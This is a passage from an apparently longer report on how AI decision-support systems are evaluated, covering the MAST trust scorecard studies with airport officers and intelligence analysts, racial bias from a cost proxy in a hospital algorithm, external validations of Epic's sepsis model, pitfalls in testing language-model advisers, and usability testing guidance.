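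The team then abandoned the design. Pilot participants and the project's stakeholders had strongly suggested that it would not work as a credible prototype for real analysts. The team also had no suitable set of posts to run it on, and creating one would have been too much work. The viewers had given good marks to features that existed only as pictures. MAST has no criterion for whether a team can build the system, so the ratings could not have revealed the problem. The method deserves some credit because step 6 requires the team to stop and reconsider, but stakeholder feedback and the team's review of its resources exposed the problem.

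For the redesign, the team used a puzzle from a 2011 data-analysis competition. The analyst's task is to search thousands of fictitious news reports for signs of a terrorist plot. READIT 2.0 sorted the reports into topics and summarised them. The high-MAST version added the features in the table above, including the topic bubbles, as well as tabs that explained the data and the technology. This time the team itself checked the mock-ups against the targets, discussing them as a group and then giving yes-or-no ratings, before building working prototypes.

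Twenty-three intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security tried the prototypes. On a 1-to-4 version of the scale, the high-MAST prototype averaged 27.8 out of 36, or about 3.1 per criterion, which is "good" but short of the "excellent" the team had aimed for. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless decided that READIT had met its objectives and ended the design work, since they had built it for research. That may have been sensible, but it meant that the target did not serve as a pass mark.

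The researchers also tried to identify which features had earned the analysts' trust. Team members voted on which parts of the scorecard related to the system's process, purpose or performance, the three kinds of information that Lee and See describe. For each kind, they arranged the analysts' ratings in a matrix P, made a second matrix F showing which parts of the scorecard each feature served, and multiplied the two:

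T = P × F

The data then contained a score for every feature from every analyst. The researchers condensed these scores into a few patterns and compared them with the analysts' answers to a trust questionnaire. The "About" tab, which explained the technology, had the strongest link with trust. A rise of one standard deviation in its scores went with a rise of 0.68 points, on a seven-point scale, in trust in READIT's purpose.

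This is weak evidence about the tab. The tab's score depends on which parts of the scorecard the designers assigned to it, not on whether anyone opened it. Everyone who had the tab also had the topic bubbles and the other extras, so the comparison cannot isolate the tab's effect.

### The test with airport officers

*Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2024) reports the main validation study. The study covers the READIT trial and a larger experiment with Facewise, a simulated tool for comparing a traveller's face with an identity photo.

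The researchers recruited 152 US Transportation Security Officers at three airports and removed six for very slow responses or very low accuracy. Of the remaining 146, half used a high-MAST version of Facewise and half used a low-MAST version. The officers imagined they were screening passengers. To create a sense of risk, the researchers told them that the last person given the assignment had failed and been demoted.

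The test set contained 80 pairs of photographs. For each pair, the officer gave an initial answer, saw the system's advice and then made a final decision. At least 40 pairs were deliberately difficult, many of them from a database of siblings. The algorithm had been 95 per cent accurate in tests during its development, but was only about 56 per cent accurate on the difficult images. The researchers didn't tell the officers this, but did warn them that the algorithm could be wrong.

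Both versions used the same algorithm to advise "same" or "different". The high-MAST version also showed a confidence level, warned if the identity document had expired or someone might have altered the photo, and included a page of further details. The software calculated confidence by measuring the mathematical distance between the two faces, comparing it with a fixed threshold, scaling the difference and converting it into a probability using the normal distribution. For example, a scaled difference of 1 would give a confidence of about 84 per cent. Salehi and colleagues do not report whether the system was right 84 per cent of the time when it showed that figure.

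The table gives the average results for both tools. An asterisk marks a difference that the researchers counted as statistically significant.

| Measure | Facewise, high-MAST | Facewise, low-MAST | READIT, high-MAST | READIT, low-MAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total MAST rating (9 to 36) | 26.5* | 21.0 | 27.8* | 19.9 |
| General trust scale (1 to 7) | 4.62* | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Trust scale covering process, purpose and performance (1 to 7) | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
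| Perceived risk of using the system (1 to 5) | 2.67* | 3.10 | 2.55* | 3.33 |
| Credibility of its results (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.23 | 5.39* | 4.44 |
| Average response time (seconds) | 13.3* | 11.3 | 274 | 214 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 2.82 out of 5 | 3.33 out of 5 |

The officers rated the high-MAST version of Facewise higher on all nine criteria. They also considered it less risky and more beneficial, and trusted it more on one of the two questionnaires. Salehi and colleagues suspect that the questionnaires gave different results because only one of them mixes positive and negative statements.

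Accuracy was two percentage points higher with the extra features. This gap is less than two pairs out of 80 and could easily have arisen by chance. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the features' true effect could be anything from a very small loss to a gain of about four points, and a four-point gain would matter at a busy airport. But the features also slowed the officers down by about two seconds per decision, and this difference was statistically significant. An airport would have to weigh this delay against a possible gain in accuracy.

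Salehi and colleagues suggest that a limited range of photographs and a poor algorithm may have hidden a benefit. The algorithm certainly made the test unlike a real checkpoint. The officers must have seen far more bad advice in half an hour than they would at work, although Facewise's errors on siblings are not directly comparable with the figure of more than 99 per cent that Nextgov gives for the airport technology. Extra trust could have quite different effects where errors are rare.

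### The test with intelligence analysts

The analysts had about an hour to use READIT to find the terrorist plot and describe it in a 250-word report. To make the task harder, the researchers had included false leads, groups of related articles that pointed to other plausible threats. Two researchers marked each report from 1 to 5 against the known answer. They gave the same mark to 17 of the 23 reports and used the lower mark for the rest.

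Reports from the high-MAST group scored 2.82 on average, against 3.33 for the low-MAST group, so the experiment gives no sign that better ratings led to better reports. It also does not show that the high-MAST version made analysts perform worse. One group had only 11 people and the other 12, and marks varied a lot within each, so the experiment could have missed a difference of a full mark in either direction. Cohen and colleagues report that the high-MAST group also took ten minutes longer on average, but this difference was not significant.

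The topic bubbles may have misled analysts. A bubble's size showed how often a topic came up, but people in pilot tests thought it showed the topic's importance. An analyst who made that mistake could easily have followed a false lead that got a lot of coverage. The researchers explained the bubbles in a training video but did not check whether the analysts had understood.

The two versions of READIT differed most on "analysis of alternatives", scoring 2.91 and 1.25 out of 4. But the feature that caused this difference only changed the order in which topics appeared. The analysts faced several competing explanations for the same threat, so a real alternative would have been a second explanation with the evidence for and against it. As designed, READIT could score well without offering such an explanation.

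### Scoring well on the test you were built for

An obvious objection to the study is that its ratings were predictable. The researchers built one version of each tool to do well on MAST and another to do badly, then used MAST to show that the first was better.

Salehi and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the raters did not help design the tools or the scorecard and so had no reason to favour one version. They also argue that researchers must show that MAST can distinguish between systems designed to differ on it before testing it more widely.

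The reply is reasonable but incomplete. A design team can fail to get its intentions across, as READIT's did on uncertainty, customer relevance and visualisation, where the analysts' ratings of the versions did not differ significantly. The study therefore shows that users notice many of the features that MAST encourages. But using independent raters removes only one kind of bias, and the way these raters gave their ratings introduces another.

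Each MAST question came with a description of the relevant features in the version the person had used. For the uncertainty question, officers in the high-MAST group read that the system displayed a certainty score, while those in the low-MAST group read that it did not indicate its confidence. People who have just read that a feature is missing will probably give a lower mark, whether or not they noticed its absence during the task.

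The accuracy ratings suggest that this happened. The high-MAST group gave Facewise 2.82 out of 4 for accuracy, against 2.42 from the low-MAST group, although the algorithm was the same. The two groups hardly differed on the credibility questionnaire, which also asked how accurate the results appeared but did not include those descriptions.

The biggest gap in the Facewise ratings was on "distinguishing", at 3.19 against 2.15. In intelligence reporting, this standard means separating evidence from assumptions, but the Facewise feature behind it was a check for expired or altered documents. The check is useful, but it has little to do with the standard and doesn't help an officer decide whether two photographs show the same person. The confidence figure helped to earn marks under uncertainty, alternatives, logic and accuracy, so this one number counted several times towards the total.

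Some of the extra information could even have misled people. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, mentions that only the high-MAST group could look up the algorithm's performance. The figures came from its training data, so an officer who found them would have overestimated the quality of its advice on siblings, which was little better than chance.

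A better experiment would vary the algorithm and the screen separately. Four groups would each get a different combination of a good or poor algorithm and a plain screen or one with a full set of MAST features. If the poor algorithm with the MAST features got the highest marks, the scorecard would be measuring presentation. Researchers could also apply MAST to systems whose developers had never heard of it. Cohen and colleagues cite work that applied the scorecard to air traffic control, satellite images and cyberattacks, but Erik Blasch, one of the scorecard's creators, co-wrote all of it. Blasch and James Sung, another of the creators, also co-wrote the validation study.

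### What the ratings do predict

MAST ratings predict people's other opinions of a system quite well. Among the airport officers, differences in the total rating accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in one trust score and 37 per cent in the other. Among the analysts, the figures were 58 and 61 per cent. Salehi and colleagues also combined trust, perceived benefit, credibility and risk using principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns underlying many measurements. The main pattern was roughly an average of all of them, with risk counting against the system. MAST totals closely followed this general impression.

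Since the same people answered all the questions in one sitting, some of the agreement probably reflects their mood and how generously they scored. Even without that problem, the agreement would only link one set of opinions to another. The study did not establish whether people trusted the system when it was right and doubted it when it was wrong. Salehi and colleagues say it might be possible to analyse this for Facewise. The 2023 version warns that higher ratings might not lead to better joint performance. The 2024 version adds that the link between MAST and trustworthiness "remains an open question", which is a fair reading of the results.

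A scorecard may do harm if it raises trust in a system without improving the system's advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, found that systems that explain their suggestions can increase clinicians' trust, but clinicians may then trust incorrect suggestions too much. MAST rewards explanations, among other features.

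A later conference paper by Cohen, Mancenido, Grimm and Chiou (2024) looked more closely at the face-matching case. In their account of PADTHAI-MM, Cohen and colleagues say the later paper showed that how people interact with the AI helps explain when and how MAST-inspired features lead to better decisions. This is plausible because much of the extra information in Facewise was behind a "View Details" button, and an officer who never pressed it could still have given the system credit for that information. A developer who wants to know whether a feature works should therefore record who uses it and whether their decisions improve, as well as asking for a rating.

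### Whether raters agree

A scorecard is of limited use if the result depends on who fills it in. Salehi and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91 for MAST in both experiments. Alpha measures internal consistency, so this result means that people who gave a high mark on one criterion tended to give high marks on the others. It does not show that two people would give the same system the same mark. An alpha this high may also mean that the nine criteria capture one overall impression, and Cohen and colleagues accept that some of them may be redundant.

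Among officers who had used the same version of Facewise, total ratings had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, two such officers would differ by about 6.5 points on average, which is more than the 5.5-point difference between the versions. If one officer were picked at random from each group, the one with the low-MAST version would give the higher total about a quarter of the time.

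Averages are much more dependable. By the same rough calculation, comparing the averages of ten officers from each group would put the versions in the right order about 98 times in 100. Each officer saw only one version, so a strict officer and a generous one might still have agreed on which was better if they had seen both. Trained assessors might agree more closely than users do, but neither Blasch and colleagues nor Salehi and colleagues tested this.

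For now, MAST is most useful during design, before the system is built. If several likely users give a mock-up a low mark for sourcing, the team can still fix the problem easily. The team should look at each criterion separately, since a high total can include a 0 on an important one, and should use something other than MAST to set its pass marks for accuracy and joint performance. A buyer shouldn't choose between two products on their MAST totals, particularly if the vendors filled in the scorecards themselves.

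### A checklist that leads to tests

A newer set of checklists from US defence avoids some of these problems because its main output is a test plan. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) propose the checklists in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* to help military testers decide what to examine. One covers derived requirements, the detailed requirements that a programme office writes when it breaks down its top-level goals.

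It has 14 items. The person leading the tests goes through them with the programme manager and other specialists, checking, for example, whether end users helped to develop the requirements, whether the requirements identify possible biases, and whether they define what the system does outside the model's safe operating limits. That last item would have been a good one to raise about Patriot. Each answer leads to a recommendation for the test plan, as in these two examples:

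| Item | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements define the limits of the hardware | Test up to those limits | Test until the hardware fails |
| There is a procedure for replacing the model | Have an AI specialist examine the documents | Ask for a demonstration of retraining and redeployment during live testing |

Missing information lowers a MAST score, but here it leads to a test that could supply the information. This is a better use of a checklist because nobody has to decide how many points to deduct for a missing procedure.

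The approach still gives programmes a reason to produce paperwork. A programme with a poor written procedure for replacing its model may face only a document review, while one with no written procedure has to demonstrate that it can replace the model. Testers would learn more by asking for the demonstration in both cases.

The checklist also comes with an odd definition of trustworthiness, which Pomales and Charnetzki take from a NIST glossary and which concerns how well a system protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. A face-matching system could meet this definition and still mistake one sister for another, and a tester who took the definition literally would not assess the quality of the system's advice. The definition matters less in practice than it might, because Pomales and Charnetzki also refer to NIST's broader list of characteristics and several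 checklist items go beyond security.

Pomales and Charnetzki give no figures on whether different testers reach the same answers. Testers would probably agree on hardware limits, which are either in the documents or not, but they could easily disagree on whether the requirements "prioritize" interpretable models. There is also no evidence yet that the answers predict how a system will perform. Pomales and Charnetzki are looking for partners to try out the recommendations in pilot projects. A useful pilot would have two test leads complete the checklist separately for the same programme, run the full set of tests regardless of their answers, and then check whether systems with more "no" answers had more failures.

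## What can be established about the model before anyone uses it?

Some of the tests that a checklist leads to require users or a live setting, but many need only the model and a set of past cases with known outcomes. The developer keeps some cases out of training, runs the finished model on them and compares its output with what happened. These tests are fairly cheap, and a hospital can repeat them on its own patients before any nurse sees an alert. But a model can score well on them even if it predicts the wrong thing.

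### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and more appointments. Places are scarce, so software ranks the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using data on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at an academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of its risk score qualified for the programme automatically.

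The score predicted each patient's medical costs, and did so well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, largely because of unequal access to care. A model that predicted spending correctly was therefore bound to understate Black patients' illness, even though its developers had left race out of the data.

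To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Cost was a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a model predicts in place of the one people care about. Tests on stored cases usually score a model against its own target, so they cannot reveal a bad target. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with diagnoses, blood pressure readings and laboratory results. They then trained new models the same way on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7 per cent when it was chronic conditions.

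Chronic conditions are a proxy too, since a condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it. The programme is meant for the patients it would help most, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume these are the patients with the greatest needs.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, and worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that changing the target reduced the bias by 84 per cent. That figure comes from an experiment, so it does not show that hospitals received a corrected product. In October 2019, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose product it was, to show that the software did not discriminate or stop using it. Star Tribune's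 *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* quotes the company's reply that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The reply is a good defence of the model's verification (whether it does what it was designed to do), but the complaint was about its validation (whether that design suits its use).

A 2024 federal rule prohibits discrimination through decision-support tools in patient care. Health providers had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* describes the government's enforcement plans as unclear.

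*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) recommends a "proxy audit" before deployment, in which the developer and the hospital ask what the target measures, and for whom. Software may help with this. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tried the AEquity method on the same health-cost problem, comparing three possible targets using the records of only 1,024 patients. However, someone still has to think of a better target and have data on it.

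### From accuracy to false alarms

Suppose the target is sound and a hospital tests an alert on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are ill. The alert has a sensitivity of 80 per cent, so it flags 16 of the 20. Its specificity is 90 per cent, so it correctly leaves 90 per cent of the 980 well patients alone and flags the other 98. Its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are right, is 16 out of 114, or 14 per cent.

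The share of alerts that are right depends heavily on how common the illness is. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were ill, the same alert would flag 160 ill patients and 80 well ones, so two-thirds of its alerts would be right.

Discrimination is a model's ability to give ill patients higher scores than well ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen well one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not depend directly on how common the illness is or where the hospital sets its alert threshold. This makes it convenient for comparing models but of little use to a ward that needs to know how many false alarms to expect.

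The AUROC does not measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a developer halved every predicted risk, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a patient with a 20 per cent risk would appear to have a 10 per cent risk. To check calibration, assessors group patients with similar predictions and compare the average prediction in each group with the share who fell ill. Good calibration is not enough on its own. If 20 of 1,000 patients fell ill, a model that gave every patient a risk of 2 per cent would match the observed frequency exactly but would not identify which patients were at higher risk.

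### Whether the alert is worth having

Net benefit combines true and false alarms in one figure:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of ill patients the alert flags, FP is the number of well patients it flags, and n is the total number of patients. The threshold p is the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. A doctor who would act at a risk of 10 per cent accepts nine unnecessary actions for each useful one, so a false alarm is given one-ninth the weight of a correct alert. At a threshold of 20 per cent, it is given a quarter of the weight.

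| | p = 10% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged, TP/n | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Weighted false alarms | 0.098 × 1/9 = 0.011 | 0.098 × 1/4 = 0.0245 |
| Net benefit | about +0.005 | about −0.009 |

Acting on nobody gives a net benefit of 0. Using the alert is therefore better than acting on nobody when p is 10 per cent, where it is equivalent to finding five ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms, but worse when p is 20 per cent. The alert's net benefit is 0 when p equals its positive predictive value, 14 per cent.

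The right value of p depends on what the alert is for. If it sends a nurse to repeat a blood pressure reading, 10 per cent may be too cautious. If it starts a course of strong antibiotics, the hospital might insist on 20 per cent or more. The hospital should choose p before it sees the results, so that a supplier can't pick the value that suits the product. *Trust at every step* (Antweiler and Fuchs, 2025) recommends this order more generally, with "trust quality gates" whose criteria a team sets before development and checks during implementation.

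The formula can overstate the benefit of alerts because it counts every true alarm as a full success, even if staff already know that the patient is ill. If doctors are already treating 10 of the 16 patients, only six alerts are useful, and net benefit at 10 per cent falls to about −0.005.

### The Epic sepsis model at other hospitals

In an outside validation, people other than the developer test a model on patients whose data was not used to build it. The best-known case involves a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health record software to a large share of US hospitals. The model, released in 2018, scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

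*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

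The disagreement was partly about the ground truth. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, was imprecise. Later results were little better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies of the model and got 0.65. Epic made the fair point to TechTarget, for *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the review mostly covered its first-generation models.

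Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, and the second version did better on every measure at every site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still had the original.

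Two other Boston-area groups used silent trials of version 2. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) reported theirs in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) reported theirs in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The 2021 sensitivity and positive predictive value below come from a review, *Augmentation or erosion* (2026).

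| Test | Version | AUROC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2, tuned locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, tuned locally | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not tuned | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Version 2 finds many more of the patients, but most of its alerts are still false. With the results from Tuttle and colleagues, the formula gives a net benefit of about +0.007 at p = 10 per cent and −0.010 at 20 per cent, the same reversal as in the worked example. Dutta and colleagues also found a benefit only at low values of p.

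The reported average calibration error, about five percentage points, is larger than the proportion of patients who had sepsis, 2.9 per cent. A score of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent risk, and the scores mean different things at different hospitals. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set its threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients with sepsis or produce far too many alerts.

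Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who became septic within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using such early scores. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would cut the sensitivity there from 60 to about 42 per cent.

Results also depend on what the assessor counts. The AUROCs in the table treat each hospital visit as one case. Tuttle and colleagues used the model's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or in the whole stay if the patient never had it. This ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later became septic. The AUROC was also raised because patients without sepsis typically left within five hours, which gave the model little time to be wrong about them. When the researchers scored each prediction separately, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there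 were 24 false alerts for every true one. It fell to 0.53 when they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for too many alerts.

Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 when they scored predictions separately, so 0.62 should not be taken as the model's true performance, although their version was tuned. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUROC hour by hour and averaged the results, which probably gave less weight to high scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis began. Still, ward staff receive alerts one at a time, so a hospital should ask for both figures.

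### Why one hospital's result may not hold at the next

Some patients are harder to rank by sepsis risk than others. For sepsis within eight hours, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal readings. The same software will therefore tend to perform worse in a hospital with many very sick patients. Across nine hospitals, the original model also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

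Some models do perform well outside the health system where they were developed. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch at another health system and found AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960. The tests were in emergency departments, so they are weak evidence of how the model would perform in intensive care.

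Local tuning complicates outside validation because each hospital ends up with a slightly different model. Wong, Currey and colleagues had no untuned version to compare with theirs, so they could not tell how much the tuning helped. A buyer needs results from its own patients for the version it will run.

### When the ground truth depends on the doctors

Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. The number of patients with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one common in research and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance, so an assessor could raise or lower the score by choosing a different definition.

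Another weakness of the research definition, Sepsis-3, is that, as these studies apply it, it counts patients as septic only if a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics. If everyone overlooks a patient's sepsis and the model correctly flags it, the alert counts as a false alarm. Alerts for the patients they could help most may therefore lower the model's measured performance.

The opposite problem arises when a model merely picks up signs that doctors are already worried, like the blood tests in the earlier hypothetical hospital. Assessors can check for this by discarding predictions made after the first sign of suspicion. When Wong, Currey and colleagues did so, the AUROC for version 2 fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also conclude that the model held up, but the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell substantially, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they kept only predictions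 made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a test commonly ordered when sepsis is suspected.

### Results for different groups

An average can hide large differences between groups. Tuttle and colleagues found that, with one threshold for all patients, version 2 caught 67 per cent of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35 per cent in those under 34. It also falsely flagged about a third of the older patients without sepsis, but fewer than one in 100 of the younger ones. The 35 per cent figure is imprecise because the younger group had only 54 cases, but the pattern suggests that a hospital should consider separate thresholds by age.

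Differences by race were smaller. Sensitivity was 63 per cent for White patients and 60 per cent for Black patients, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found no major differences beyond those they associated with how common sepsis was in each group. These results are reassuring only if doctors recognise sepsis equally well in every group. Suppose that 100 patients in each of two groups have sepsis, and doctors recognise 90 in the first group and 60 in the second. A model that flags 54 of the 90 and 36 of the 60, and none of the patients doctors missed, has a measured sensitivity of 60 per cent in both groups, but its true sensitivity is 54 per cent in the first and 36 per cent in the second.

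Assessors can also miss a model's poor performance for a group because the data do not identify that group. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025) cites Dutch research in which SCORE2, a European heart-risk calculator, performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status. Breaking results down by age, sex and race would not directly show this difference.

### When the adviser is a large language model

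A large language model can read notes that a conventional model cannot use. If it only extracts facts from them, such as a nurse's remark that a patient seems confused, and another model turns those facts into a score, all the tests above still apply. Testing is harder when the language model writes the advice itself.

Free text has no obvious threshold for what counts as an alert, so "Sepsis is possible; consider cultures if the fever persists" might be scored as an alert or as a miss. Assessors need a marking scheme that separates the diagnosis, the recommended action, its urgency and any invented facts, because an answer can name the right illness and the wrong dose. Calibration is also hard to assess. Assessors can ask the model for a percentage, or ask it the same question many times and count the answers, but the two methods may give different results.

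The model's answer may also change with the wording of the question or the order of the notes. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 cases right with one wording and 80 with another. It could be right with both wordings on as few as 60 cases. Assessors should run each case in several versions and report how often the answer changes, as well as the average score.

Contamination can inflate a model's test score when the test cases, or discussions of them, were in its training data. If a model has memorised 30 of 100 published cases and can solve 60 per cent of the rest, it scores 72 per cent, although its accuracy on new patients is nearer 60 per cent. Unpublished hospital records created after training ended are a safer test. Rewording old cases helps less, since a model may still reproduce the memorised answer.

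Marking thousands of written answers takes clinicians a long time, so developers often use another language model as the grader. The grader's mistakes then affect the result. Imagine one that passes 95 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. An adviser that is right 70 per cent of the time would get a pass rate of 72.5 per cent, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time would get 65. The grader flatters both and narrows the gap between them. If clinicians mark a sample of the same answers, assessors can estimate the grader's error rates and correct for them:

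true accuracy = (pass rate − wrong answers passed) / (correct answers passed − wrong answers passed)

All the terms are proportions. For the first adviser, this gives (0.725 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.70. The correction fails if the grader is more lenient with one adviser than the other, for instance because that adviser's writing style resembles the grader's. Clinicians should therefore mark a sample from each adviser without knowing which adviser wrote what.

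### What stored cases leave out

Stored cases record what happened under the care that patients received, so they cannot show what would have happened if an alert had brought a doctor to the bedside two hours earlier. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44 per cent lower after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model, which performed poorly in outside tests. They also warn that the hospital may simply have started to identify milder cases. A model's AUROC, whether low or high, does not establish whether using the model will benefit patients.

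Small samples also limit what testing can establish. In the worked example, the sensitivity of 80 per cent was measured on only 20 ill patients, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 per cent. More cases would narrow that range, but proving that a dangerous failure is rare can take far more data than most hospitals have. Even a very large set of stored cases cannot show whether nurses will keep responding to an alert that is wrong six times out of seven, or whether they will make better decisions when they do.

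## What can interviews, questionnaires and simulations reveal about use?

A sepsis alert that does well on stored records still has to make sense to a nurse in the middle of a shift. Developers can learn a lot about this before the system affects any patient by giving a prototype to its intended users, watching what they do and asking them about it. This helps developers find misunderstandings and awkward screens, but it is weak evidence that the system's advice deserves trust.

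### Trying out a prototype

In a walkthrough, a facilitator takes a user through the screens and asks what they think each item means and what they would do next. The screens can be drawings, so a team can start before it has a model. If a nurse mistakes a score of 60 for a 60 per cent risk, the walkthrough will probably reveal this within minutes.

In a think-aloud session, users work through a case and say what is going through their minds. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) used this method with clinicians who received treatment recommendations from an AI system. One clinician was surprised that a recommendation depended on a change in blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. The clinicians also rated cases as more difficult when they had the AI's advice and explanations. The extra evidence may have prompted them to consider more factors, particularly when the advice went against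 their own judgement, so the higher ratings don't necessarily indicate a fault. Thinking aloud takes time, however, and may make people more careful than they are at work.

A simulated task is closer to the job than an interview or questionnaire. A hospital could stage a shift with eight patients, a ringing phone and some alerts that the researchers know are wrong. Because every participant faces the same difficulties, the researchers can compare people or designs. In free play, users have a goal but no script, so they may find shortcuts that the designers did not foresee, such as using a sepsis score to decide who gets a bed. Free play is better for discovering problems than for comparing designs, because two users may never meet the same situation.

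Small tests are much more likely to find common problems than rare ones. The chance that at least one of five participants will run into a fault is 87 per cent if it affects one user in three, but 23 per cent if it affects one in 20.

### Why golden crews mislead

Testers use the term "golden crew" for a hand-picked group of unusually skilled and well-prepared users. Project teams like to use them because they need little training and can describe faults precisely. But they compensate for faults that ordinary users could not handle. In a test, a crew that knew how Patriot misclassified aircraft might have held its fire, but nobody had taught the crews of 2003 about the problem.

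Experience can affect opinions as well as performance. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports an experiment with 128 people, 59 per cent of whom used tools for explaining AI at least once a week. Those who used them more often tended to report more trust and better understanding, so a hospital cannot assume that nurses who have never seen such a tool would give the same ratings.

Experts are still useful for finding dangerous faults early, but for the main test a hospital should include new starters, agency nurses and night staff, and give them only the training it will provide after release.

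### The Pentagon's guide

In May 2024, the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced a set of frameworks for testing AI (CDAO, 2024). They cover the model, its integration with other systems, its use in operations, and how well a system suits the people who work with it (human-systems integration).

The human-systems framework has 13 concepts for testers to consider. The main ones include mental models and awareness of system limits, which concern what users understand, and workload and usability, which concern the demands of using the system. Trust is separate from both groups, since someone can trust a system a lot but understand little of it. The table lists common measures, with examples for a hospital alert.

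| Concept | What testers need to know | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mental models | How users think the system works | Ask them to predict the score for a new patient and explain why |
| Awareness of system limits | Whether users know when it is likely to fail | Mix in patients it was not built for, and ask which scores to doubt |
| Workload | How much effort the task takes | NASA-TLX questionnaire |
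| Usability | Whether users can operate it easily | Time taken, mistakes made and the System Usability Scale |
| Trust | Whether users expect it to help them | A trust questionnaire before and after they see it fail |

The framework is guidance, and CDAO's website still listed it in July 2026. DoD's guidebook for tests during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), also includes human-systems integration and "calibrated trust" among the areas to test, partly to avoid costly rework.

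### Measuring usability, workload and awareness

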